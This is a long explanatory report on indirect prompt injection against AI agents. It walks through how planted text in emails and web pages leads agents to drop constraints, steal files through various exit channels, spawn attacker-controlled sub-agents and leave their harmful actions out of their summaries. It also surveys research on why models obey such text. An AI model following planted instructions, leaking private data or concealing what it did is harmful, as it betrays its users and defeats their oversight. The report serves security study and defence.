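# Attacks that turn AI agents against their own safeguards or extract private data

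## What an AI agent is and why the text it reads matters

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and acting on what they return. The tools may search the web, open files, read and send email, run code or query a database. Strangers wrote much of the text these tools return, since anyone can publish a web page or send a message to an email address they know. An attacker can therefore plant text where an agent will read it. The text may get the agent to violate its safety constraints, which are the limits that its training, its developer's instructions or the product's rules set on its behaviour. It may also get the agent to reveal private data.

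### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The program around the model, known as the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of it to the model. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the text it sent before, and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model produces a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

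A model's context is everything it reads at one time. In Codex, the context starts with general instructions, tool definitions, a description of what the agent may do on the machine, the folder it is working in, and the user's request. Tool outputs, which are any text or images a tool returns, are added after these. Each message has a role, and the roles rank in priority from system to developer, user and assistant. This order sets how much weight the model should give each message. Because of how models process text, it does not isolate one part of the context from another.

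Bolin also mentions, in discussing efficiency, that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. This matters for security too, because a web page that the agent opened at its third step is still in the prompt at its thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the history to save space. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, and a note based on a hostile page can influence the agent days later.

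### Instructions from a stranger

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content an agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. Most earlier work on manipulating language models had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's software asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate, who has no access to the software, adds a line to their CV that the recruiter never sees and that tells the model to approve it.

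Prompt injection is easy to confuse with a jailbreak, which is input that makes a model do what its safety constraints forbid. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In the familiar kind of jailbreak, the user is the attacker, rewording a request to get around the model's refusal. In an indirect injection, a third party writes the text, and the user is often the one harmed, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

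The confusion is understandable because usage differs. NIST treats a jailbreak as something the user does directly. *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, also applies the word to text planted in web pages, and an attack can be both a jailbreak and an injection. But many injections involve no jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Forwarding an email, for example, is a normal task that a model has no general reason to refuse, but it becomes a problem when the request comes from an attacker.

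In a training-data poisoning attack, the attacker slips samples into the data a developer uses to train a model, which alters the model itself. NIST's examples include a hidden trigger phrase that later works as a universal jailbreak. An indirect injection leaves the model unchanged and works only while the hostile text is in the context. Researchers also speak of "poisoning" an agent's memory or the document store it searches, but those attacks change what the model reads and involve no retraining.

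Agents can also leak data without an attacker. An assistant might attach the wrong file, or put a salary figure into a summary that goes to the whole team. Greshake and colleagues noted that Bing Chat produced its unsettling early outputs without any adversarial prompting, and that retrieved text can trigger unwanted behaviour by accident. An accident and an attack may look alike in a log, but an accidental error that happens once in ten thousand tasks will probably stay about that rare, whereas an attacker who finds the input that causes it can supply that input on purpose.

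### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem, in which someone without the authority to do something tricks a program that has it into doing it for them. Franklin and colleagues trace the term to a 1988 paper by Hardy and describe data theft through agents as a case of it. Suppose a thief tricks an assistant into emailing them a contract. The mail server receives a request from the account owner's own assistant, with valid credentials, and has no grounds to refuse. The thief has stolen no password and broken no access rule, and the request passes every check because the assistant is authorized to send the email.

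David C argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. Anyone judging the risk should therefore ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. This gives an upper bound, since the attacker has to work through a model that may ignore the planted text or fail to carry out its instructions. The bound is useful because it depends on a list of tools that the developer can read rather than on a guess about how the model will behave.

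### What a thief needs

Willison (2025) gives a simpler test for data theft in the June blog post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. If an agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate outwards, it is open to exfiltration, meaning that private data can be moved to a place the attacker can read.

An AI assistant might handle correspondence for the owner of a small firm, with permission to read the inbox and a folder of client contracts and to send email. A stranger emails the firm and includes instructions meant for the assistant. When the owner asks for a summary of new mail the next morning, the assistant reads the stranger's message along with the rest, follows the instructions in it, opens the contracts and sends one to the stranger. It then writes the summary, and the owner may not notice that it did anything else.

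Now suppose the assistant has no private data. It has lost the inbox and the contracts, and only researches suppliers on the open web. A hostile page might still get it to send an email, but the email would contain nothing worth stealing, apart from whatever the owner had typed into the request. (That exception can matter: people type a good deal into requests.)

The agent could instead keep access to the contracts but see no untrusted content, working only on documents its owner wrote. Outsiders then couldn't give it instructions, because none of their text would reach its context. This is nearly impossible to arrange for a mail assistant, since an inbox is both private data and untrusted content.

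Finally, suppose the assistant can read everything but has no way to send anything out. It may still follow the stranger's instructions, and may even open the contracts, but the stranger receives nothing. The difficulty is finding every way data could get out. Removing the "send" button is not enough because, as Willison points out, any tool that can make a web request can leak data, whether it calls another service, loads an image or only shows a link for the user to click.

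According to Willison, when researchers have reported thefts of this kind, vendors have usually responded by blocking the route by which the data left. This is a sensible choice because an assistant without private data or outside content would be of little use to most people. The fix helps less when users assemble an agent from separate parts. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into agents, encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers, and three tools that look harmless can together meet all three conditions. A single tool can sometimes meet them all. GitHub's official connector could read both private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could open pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried the private material out.

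An attacker needs a way to get data out in order to steal it, but can do other kinds of harm without one. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, a design guideline for developers, lists exfiltration alongside forcing the agent to act on the user's behalf and disrupting systems. The stranger's email could get the same assistant to delete the inbox, or to send clients an insulting message in the owner's name. The attacker needs only untrusted content and a tool that changes something. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts, concedes that the three conditions cover only theft. He also objects to an early version of Meta's diagram that labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to make changes as "safe". Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

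Some attacks work even on an assistant that can only read and answer. Greshake and colleagues describe injections that make a model summarise a document wrongly or hide a source from the user. The three conditions are therefore a good test for one serious harm, but a developer who treats them as a general safety check will miss others.

### The DeepMind classification

This report follows *AI Agent Traps* in treating broken safeguards and stolen data as one subject. Franklin and colleagues call hostile content aimed at agents a "trap" and sort traps into six classes by what they target. One class, "behavioural control", targets the agent's actions. It includes jailbreaks embedded in outside material, prompts that induce the agent to exfiltrate data, and content that gets an agent to start other agents that serve the attacker. The other five classes cover what the agent perceives, how it reasons,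 what it remembers and learns, how many agents behave together, and the human who oversees the agent.

The paper acknowledges that the classes overlap. For example, a hidden line in an email can make an assistant send off a contract. This attack belongs to perception because it exploits the difference between what people and machines see, but it also belongs to behavioural control because it controls an action. The kinds of attack within behavioural control are often used in sequence, with a jailbreak making the data theft possible.

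The strength of the evidence varies by class of trap. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. But the paper itself describes the traps for groups of agents and for human overseers as "more theoretical", and finds only "some early evidence" that attackers can plant sub-agents. Behavioural control is among the better-understood classes, and the paper cites a fair amount of experimental work on embedded jailbreaks and data theft.

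### What the attacker controls and knows

NIST sorts attackers by what they can control, such as the training data, the model itself or the queries sent to it. Indirect injection requires only what NIST calls resource control, the ability to modify something the model will take in while it runs, such as a web page or a document. The usual assumption is that the attacker writes one piece of content and cannot control the user's request, the developer's instructions or the choice of tools.

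Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system they target. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's internal parameters. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about its internals, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Greshake and colleagues stress that their attacks required little technical skill, money or knowledge of the model. Black-box access to a commercial product can still give an attacker a lot to work with, because they can often open an ordinary account and practise against the same assistant the victim uses. An adaptive attacker revises attempts after seeing how the target or its defence responds, and a test's result depends greatly on whether it included one.

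### Reading an attack success rate

Researchers mostly report results as an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. These two rates can differ widely. For example, if researchers make ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario is also 5% if the successes all fall in five scenarios, but it is 50% if they fall in 50 different ones.

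If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate the risk when an attacker repeats a text that the model reliably ignores, or understate it when an adaptive attacker improves with practice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), summarised in Willison's series, tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

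An attack's success rate per attempt is a natural measure for someone who will receive one hostile email, but the rate after many attempts is more relevant to a company whose assistant reads mail for a million people, because the attacker can keep sending emails.

Reported success rates also depend on what the testers counted as success. Franklin and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark for web agents, in which simple injections written by people partly took over the agent in up to 86% of scenarios, but attackers completed their full goal in substantially fewer. An agent has to stray from its task before it can finish the attacker's, so the rate of partial takeover on a test is always at least as high as the rate of completed attacks.

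## How the attacks proceed

After planting text for an agent, an attacker does very little, because if the attack works, the model finds the data, picks the tools and carries out the remaining steps. Franklin and colleagues group three patterns under behavioural control: embedded jailbreaks, data theft and sub-agents that serve the attacker. All three can start from one message to the small firm's email assistant, which the owner has asked to summarise the morning's new mail.

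### Dropping a constraint

Suppose the developer has told the assistant never to send client files outside the firm. The attacker has to get a message into the assistant's context, which is easy because the assistant reads all new mail, and then get the model to set the rule aside. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls the first step injection and the second a jailbreak. The injection ends once the text is in the context, and the jailbreak is whatever gets the model past a limit that would otherwise stop it. The paper compares the jailbreak to privilege escalation, in which an intruder who entered a computer as an ordinary user gains an administrator's rights.

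The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because a model has no user accounts. "Privilege" here means whether the model will do something it could already do, so the attack doesn't change the assistant's list of permissions.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, in which a stranger's text could be mistaken for permission. The email looks like a routine follow-up about staffing, with a list of plausible chores. Partway through, the writer claims that the recipient's assistant is fully authorized to process employee details and send them to an outside system. The model can't check this from the message alone. OpenAI compares such attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people, as when a customer talks a support worker into an undeserved refund. Attackers don't necessarily hide the text. Franklin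 and colleagues describe embedded jailbreaks as ordinary visible elements, and the experiments they cite include fake phone notifications and pop-up windows.

At this step the attacker chooses the wording and timing, and falsely claims the authority of the developer, who set the rule and could lift it. One defence would be to train the model to ignore claims of permission in tool outputs. Another would be to have the mail software itself refuse to attach client files to outgoing messages, so that an attacker who convinces the model still doesn't get the contract.

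Some attacks skip this step because the model has no reason to refuse the instruction. If the developer had set no rule about client files, the assistant might have forwarded the contract like any other attachment. So the same email can be a jailbreak against one assistant and a plain injection against another, depending on the constraints each developer chose.

### Taking a contract

The theft of a contract breaks down into five steps.

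| Step | What the attacker controls | Authority borrowed | Where a defence could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | Its text, subject line and timing | None, since anyone may write to the firm | Screening of incoming mail |
| The assistant reads it for the summary | Nothing further | The owner's permission to read the inbox | Keeping the component that reads strangers' mail apart from the one that acts |
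| The model takes the text as a request | The wording already sent | The owner's standing as the person who gives the assistant its tasks | Training, and labels that mark the text as untrusted |
| The assistant opens the contracts folder | A description of the wanted file, which may be a guess | The owner's access to the files | Withholding the folder while the task is only a summary |
| The assistant sends a contract | The destination | The owner's email account and name | A check on the outgoing message, or the owner's approval |

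The attacker can't see the folder and may not know any file names, but the model can search the folder and work out which document fits a vague description.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test of Gemini models in nearly the same situation. A fictitious user mentions private details, such as a passport number, and later in the conversation asks the agent to summarise the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent emails the private details to the attacker, and fails if the agent only writes the summary. In this version the private data is already in the context, so the agent doesn't need to open a folder. Restricting its access to files would therefore not prevent the attack, and protection would have to come from the model or from a check on outgoing mail.

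Defences early in the table mostly have to judge what a text means, while those at the end can often check a fact, such as whether the firm has ever written to this address before. OpenAI considers judging meaning very hard for well-developed attacks, because deciding that an email is hostile becomes much like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore borrows two terms from software security. A *source* is a way to influence the system, and a *sink* is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The attacker needs both. For the firm's assistant, incoming mail is a source and the ability to send mail is a sink.

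Some of these attacks steal nothing. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an automated attacker, trained by the company to find weaknesses in its own browser agent, placed a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the task, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. An attacker can leave such a message in an inbox and wait for any task that leads the agent to read it, even one unrelated to the message.

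### Ways out for the data

Researchers and companies have publicly documented several kinds of exit:

- An agent that can send email or chat messages can send private data to an address the attacker reads.
- When an agent opens a web page, the site's owner receives the full address the agent requested, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that this address can itself contain private data.
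- The program that displays an agent's answer may load an image from the attacker's server automatically, which Microsoft (2025) lists as a way to leak data without any action by the user.
- A link in the answer can leak data when the user clicks it, and PromptArmor, a security company, found that chat apps which show link previews can make the same request before anyone clicks.
- Some file-storage services create download links that work without a login, so an attacker who obtains such a link can fetch the file, as Willison noted in May 2026.
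- An agent with write access to a public code repository can commit private material there for anyone to read.
- If an attacker can observe whether an agent used a certain tool, the use or non-use can reveal a single bit of information, which Microsoft calls a covert channel.

These ways of getting data out differ greatly in how much they can carry. A single bit is useless for stealing a contract, but it could answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the firm has already signed with a competitor.

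The list also shows why it is hard to say which actions count as sending. An agent can leak data even if it can write only to its owner, who is allowed to see everything. Willison describes a case in which an agent's messages could contain images hosted elsewhere, so that data left when the owner opened a message and their software loaded the image. A developer therefore has to check what other programs do with the agent's output, as well as what tools the agent has.

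### Sub-agents that serve the attacker

Some agents can start sub-agents, giving each one part of the job along with instructions and tools. Suppose the firm's assistant starts a sub-agent for each long email thread. An attacker could get the assistant to create a new sub-agent under the attacker's instructions, or get hostile text into sub-agents that the assistant would have created anyway.

Franklin and colleagues describe the planted sub-agent, an attack in which the attacker presents a problem that seems to need a specialist helper and supplies the helper's instructions. In their example, an agent managing a software project finds a suggestion in a code repository to start a reviewer. The agent starts it, and the reviewer votes to approve malicious code. At the firm, the equivalent would be an email that leads the assistant to start a "checker" for client contracts. The checker would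 have the assistant's access to the folder but would follow the attacker's instructions.

The early evidence that Franklin and colleagues cite is a study by Triedman and others, which showed that hostile content could make a main agent route work through agents the user never meant to involve. That loss of control is similar to, but not the same as, creating a new agent with instructions from the attacker.

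*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) demonstrates more directly how hostile text spreads between agents. The paper assumes that an attacker has already compromised one agent, with an email assistant as a common case, and traces what its sub-agents receive. If the framework copies the parent agent's full memory into a sub-agent, any hostile text in that memory is copied too. If the sub-agent starts others in the same way, one message can reach every agent below the one that read it.

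In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, Cai and colleagues found that sub-agents received nearly all available tools by default, including the ability to run commands on the computer. A sub-agent started only to sort newsletters could therefore do far more damage than one given only the tools for that job. Each sub-agent also keeps a copy of the assistant's memory from when it started. If the owner spots the hostile email and removes it from the assistant's memory, a sub-agent that started earlier still has the email and may go on following it. A compromised sub-agent could also shut down another one that was checking for problems.

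Some sub-agents start from a short brief for one task instead of inheriting everything, so the hostile text reaches them only if the brief includes it. Cai and colleagues call this a partial barrier. It should work better when the developer fixed the brief in advance than when the compromised parent writes it. The researchers demonstrated the weaknesses with working attacks on a standard OpenClaw installation and reproduced them with models from five other vendors, which points to the framework as the cause. Because they assumed the initial compromise, their results don't show how often an attacker would get that far.

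In this pattern the attacker may still control only one message. The attacker borrows the assistant's authority to create sub-agents and equip them. A defence could limit each sub-agent, when it is created, to the memory and tools its task needs.

### How the patterns chain

A single email can use all three patterns in sequence. At the firm, it might get the assistant to disregard the rule about client files, open a contract and hand it to a sub-agent to send. Brodt and colleagues extend this sequence to seven stages, modelled on how security specialists describe conventional malware. The attacker injects instructions, jailbreaks the agent, finds out what it can reach, stores instructions in its memory so that they outlast the session, sends it further orders, spreads the attack to other systems or people, and finally steals data or causes other harm.

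Two of these stages work differently than in a conventional attack. A conventional intruder usually studies the target before breaking in, whereas here the agent can examine its own tools and files for the attacker after the injection. The attack also spreads more easily if the agent is an assistant that writes to people. If the attacker gets it to email the firm's clients, the messages come from the owner's real account and, as Microsoft points out, pass the usual checks for forged senders.

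Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents and found that early attacks covered three stages, while some recent ones covered five. In the abstract they count "at least twenty-one" attacks that reached four or more stages, but in the introduction they count "at least fifteen", so fifteen is the safer figure. Because they chose prominent cases, the trend shows what people have managed to demonstrate, not how common long attacks are. They also warn that attackers can skip or merge stages.

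A multi-step attack can be hard to detect even when every step is visible. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that harm can come from a combination of actions that are each authorised. For example, an assistant may be authorised to read mail, open contracts and send messages, and a control that examines one action at a time could approve all three. To detect the attack, a control would have to track that a stranger's email led the assistant to open a contract and that the contract is now in an outgoing message.

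Each additional step also gives an attack another chance to fail. If an attack needs four steps and each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack works only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Real steps probably aren't independent, though, because a model that has followed instructions in a stranger's email at one step may well keep following them at the next.

### What the owner sees afterwards

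Even after the theft, the agent may give its owner a good summary, as requested. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, call a successful attack *overt* if the agent's final answer discloses it and *covert* if it doesn't. The ordinary attack success rate counts both, so it can't distinguish attacks the user could catch at once from those that leave no trace in the answer.

To find out why some attacks stay hidden, Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks on four models in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for tool-using agents. The agent stopped working right after the attacker's action in about 71% of the overt cases, but went back to the user's task before answering in about 68% of the covert ones. They think attacks stay hidden because the final answer tends to describe whatever the agent did last. An agent that sends the contract and then finishes the summary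 will mostly talk about the summary. If so, an agent can leave out the attacker's action without intending to deceive, although the order of events can't be the whole explanation, since about three in ten cases of each kind didn't follow the pattern.

Attackers can also make concealment an explicit goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public attack competition in which entrants generally had to get the agent to do something harmful and keep this out of its answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the inbox, and the assistant uses no unusual tool. The misleading summary is itself part of the harm, because the user never hears about the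 deadline.

Most agent products keep a record of tool calls that the user could inspect, but Dziemian and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because the records are long and complicated. The firm's sent-mail folder might also show the stolen contract going out, if the owner thought to look. A better defence is to have the mail program notify the owner whenever the assistant sends something, since that notice doesn't depend on what the model includes in its answer.

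### Where the boundary lies

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to recommend a printer, and it finds a product page full of confident, false claims but with no instructions to agents. The assistant believes the page and recommends a bad printer. Franklin and colleagues count such pages as traps, but place them in a separate class, "semantic manipulation", where the content distorts an agent's reasoning without giving it commands. The assistant has failed, but this is not an indirect prompt injection in the sense used here, because the assistant broke no constraint and leaked nothing, and the page could have misled the owner too. Microsoft makes a similar distinction. Text is given to a model to influence its output, and the company treats that influence as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact.

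A subtler version of the attack uses true facts but hides the attempt to steer the user. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied sellers who add instructions for agents to material about their own products. The seller knows nothing about the user, but the agent uses what it knows about the user to argue for the seller's product. No private data reaches the seller, the agent gains no permissions, and the user still makes the choice. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of simulated users who chose the seller's product rose by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments, compared with neutral material. Real people may be harder or easier to sway than simulated users.

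This counts as an indirect injection because someone with no authority over the agent is giving it instructions. Wang and colleagues point out that permission to publish content about a product doesn't include authority to direct the user's agent. But it is a borderline case for this subject, since the harm is biased advice rather than theft or an obviously broken safeguard.

Legitimate web pages can also contain instructions. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to register for a trade fair, and the instructions on the organiser's website are to fill in a form and then confirm by email. The assistant should do both, but the instructions resemble an injection because a stranger wrote them, they arrive in a tool output, and they call for sending an email. A filter that looked only for commands in web pages would block these instructions along with the attacks.

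OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, handles this through delegation. Under the spec, instructions in tool outputs have no authority by default, and a model should ignore them unless an instruction from someone with authority covers them. The owner's request to register covers the page's instructions about the form and the confirmation, but nothing else, so the assistant should refuse if the same page asks for a list of the firm's clients.

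Strictly, nobody has delegated an action that the owner didn't request but would probably like, such as adding the fair to the calendar. But under the *Model Spec*, models should also respect the intention behind a request, and a sensible human assistant might well add the date. A wrong guess would do little harm, and the AI could ask the owner.

The line is much less clear when the request is broad. OpenAI advises users of its browser agent against telling it to review their email and take whatever action is needed, because wide latitude makes it easier for hostile content to influence the agent. If the firm's owner gave that instruction, they would want the assistant to help a client who wrote to ask for a copy of their contract. But an attacker posing as the client could send the same request, and the assistant would have to work out who had sent it.

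## Why models obey text they were only meant to read

An assistant that has to identify a message's sender must rely almost entirely on text. The mail software records the address a message came from, but it passes that address to the model as more text, alongside whatever the sender wrote. The theoretical argument that models will always be open to injection has three premises: a model reads everything as one sequence, nothing inside it enforces a separation between text from different sources, and a useful agent has to let what it reads change what it does.

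### One sequence of tokens

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The markers that show each message's role are also tokens, and the model learns how much weight to give them only through training. As David C puts it, a model has no separate categories for data and instructions and only predicts the next token.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a badly written program passes it on as a command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's entry goes in, so the database can't read the entry as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the fix did not come from getting better at spotting malicious entries. Natural language has no grammar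 that would separate commands from data in this way. A request for a contract is an instruction when the assistant's owner types it, but the same words in an email are only information about what somebody wants.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a given token gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. Later layers add information from the context, so the representations of trusted and untrusted text can drift apart. Suppose someone tries to tell from a representation which kind of text it came from, and both kinds are equally common. The lowest error rate they could achieve is

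½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible judge is wrong 1% of the time.

Untrusted text also reaches the part of the computation that chooses actions. At each layer, the model builds new representations as weighted sums over the text so far, so a stranger's email contributes to the representation the model uses to pick its next tool call. Training can't rule out a bad influence, because it covers a finite number of examples and the same thing can be written in unlimited ways. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside such a model can guarantee "semantic-faithful control", which requires that two texts with the same meaning for the task always lead to the same decisions about refusing, calling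 tools and writing to memory.

The theorem concerns guarantees and gives no failure rate, so it is compatible with a model that fails once in a billion emails. It also assumes, without proof, that the representations of trusted and untrusted text still overlap after the model has taken context into account. Semantic-faithful control is at most a minimum requirement, since an assistant that obeyed every stranger, however they phrased the request, would satisfy it.

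Pant and colleagues exclude designs that enforce a separation between instructions and data, such as one where a program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow. Embedding instructions and data in the same way is also a design choice. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount, so that each token's embedding shows whether it is data or instruction.

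Even with a better architecture, agents would still have to act on what they read. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) build on this point using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its context. For example, a client may receive a copy of their own contract, but a competitor may not. An attacker can misrepresent the flow by posing as the client, manipulate the norms, or mix several flows together. They argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate, and that tightening the norms to prevent this will block some legitimate flows.

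A human secretary faces the same dilemma, and firms deal with it by giving the secretary better evidence, such as a phone number on file for each client. The argument is therefore weaker wherever an agent can check a claim against something the attacker didn't write. Both arguments give developers good reason not to treat a model's behaviour as a guarantee, though neither shows that the flaw is permanent.

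### How models infer who is speaking

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can measure how well it distinguishes between sources of text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its answer to the user. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's activity which markers surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

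They next ran the classifier on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. When the model's reasoning was correctly marked, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that it was reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as coming from the user. The style of the text had the same internal effect as the markers, and outweighed them when the two conflicted.

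The same thing happened with four open models and 200 real conversations. The researchers marked user-written text as tool output, which is roughly what a model sees in an indirect injection. The classifier still assigned a 76–88% probability to the text being user text, and never more than 20% to it being tool output.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether this confusion affects what models do. They gave agents a web page to summarise and a file of secrets to protect. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most of the models, and 26% on one. When the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to 56–70%. In a related test with harmful chat requests, removing the imitation's style but keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Imitations with an absurd argument succeeded about as often as those with a plausible one (60% and 63%),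 so the models don't seem to have been weighing the argument.

For ordinary injections, the researchers presented one fixed command to steal a file in 212 ways and sampled 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts when the classifier rated the command least like user text and in 70% when it rated the command most like user text. The classifier rates the command before the model writes anything, so its ratings predict the attack's success. The result is weaker evidence about cause because the 212 versions also differed in other ways, although the relationship held when the researchers controlled for the role each version claimed.

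Ye and colleagues also argue that current models resist injections mainly by memorising known attacks. They probed four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish roles better. If they are right, though, better memorisation has a drawback, because a model that has learned to resist requests to upload files will also resist them when they come from its owner. The model, rather than the owner, then decides what to allow.

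### Confusion or a defeated rule

An agent may leak something its instructions told it to protect because the attacker got the model to set the rule aside, or because the model mistook the planted text for part of its task and never applied the rule. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tried to separate these explanations by removing the rule.

The test agent held a fake secret and had a policy against sending it anywhere except one trusted address. It was asked to summarise a web page, using tools that only recorded what it tried to do. An attack counted as a success if the agent kept the secret when the page was clean and leaked it when the page was hostile. Ten kinds of openly worded attack never succeeded against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but pages that sought the same leak in different words succeeded in 31.9% of 160 trials.

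The researchers then removed the confidentiality policy. If it had been holding the attacks back, leaks should have risen sharply. The success rate stayed at 0% for the openly worded attacks and rose only six percentage points, to 38.1%, for the reworded ones. That rise could easily be chance, since two runs of an identical set-up had differed by eight points (51 and 64 successes out of 160). Rahman and Kim conclude that the attacks worked because the model confused data with instructions, not because they defeated its alignment.

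That conclusion is reasonable for the written policy, but removing a policy doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Something other than the policy stopped the openly worded attacks, and trained resistance is an obvious candidate. Written rules could also work if they were broad enough. When the researchers gave the agent a policy that listed many forms of disclosure and ended with a catch-all, all 120 attempts failed. Without the catch-all, 48.8% succeeded. The original policy may have done little because the model didn't recognize that it covered the pages' requests.

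Rahman and Kim also tried several of their pages on the ChatGPT product, which resisted in all 48 valid trials. They couldn't tell whether the reason was a different model, a filter or something else.

### False data without an instruction

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that an attacker could misdirect an agent by giving it false data, even if the model never mistook anything in a tool output for an instruction.

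An email contains both data that the agent has some reason to trust and data that it doesn't. The mail system supplies the sender's address, while the sender writes the body, which could say anything. In a data injection, the attacker writes something in the body that the model mistakes for data from the mail system. Say the owner of the small firm asks the assistant to send a copy of their contract to any client who has requested one. A stranger's email could include text that looks to the model like a separate message from a real client. The assistant would then follow the owner's instruction, wrongly believing that a client had made the request.

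Choi and colleagues divide the model's context into instructions *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*. The attacker's text always arrives in *U*. In an ordinary injection, the model treats that text as part of *I*, and in a data injection, it treats the text as part of *T*. A defense that perfectly separated *I* from the rest of the context would therefore stop ordinary injections but not data injections.

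Conventional software is less prone to this mistake because it follows exact rules about where one field ends and the next begins. A model infers the structure from how the text looks, and Choi and colleagues found that models accept imitations that a conventional program would reject. The product page full of false claims about a printer could also mislead the owner, but an owner looking at their own inbox would see this attack as one email from a stranger.

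The researchers added 108 data injections to the AgentDojo tasks and tested them on an agent using GPT-5.2. The data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for 935 ordinary injections. This gap probably overstates the difference between the two kinds of attack, because the data injections were new, while the ordinary ones came from an existing public set that developers have had time to train against.

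A defence that separates instructions from data by design is a better test of the theoretical point. In one such system, the model that chooses the tools never sees untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text and passes on values such as a name or an amount. Data injections still succeeded against this system 25.0% of the time, because the second model extracted false values and the system acted on them.

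### Training models to rank their sources

Developers have mostly tried to fix the problem inside the model by training it to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. In the original version, system messages came first, then user messages, then tool outputs. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the ranking as a procedure. It starts with every possible response and goes through the roles from highest to lowest, each time keeping only the responses that satisfy that role's instructions. If a role's instructions would leave no responses, the procedure skips them. So if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should ignore the user's request.

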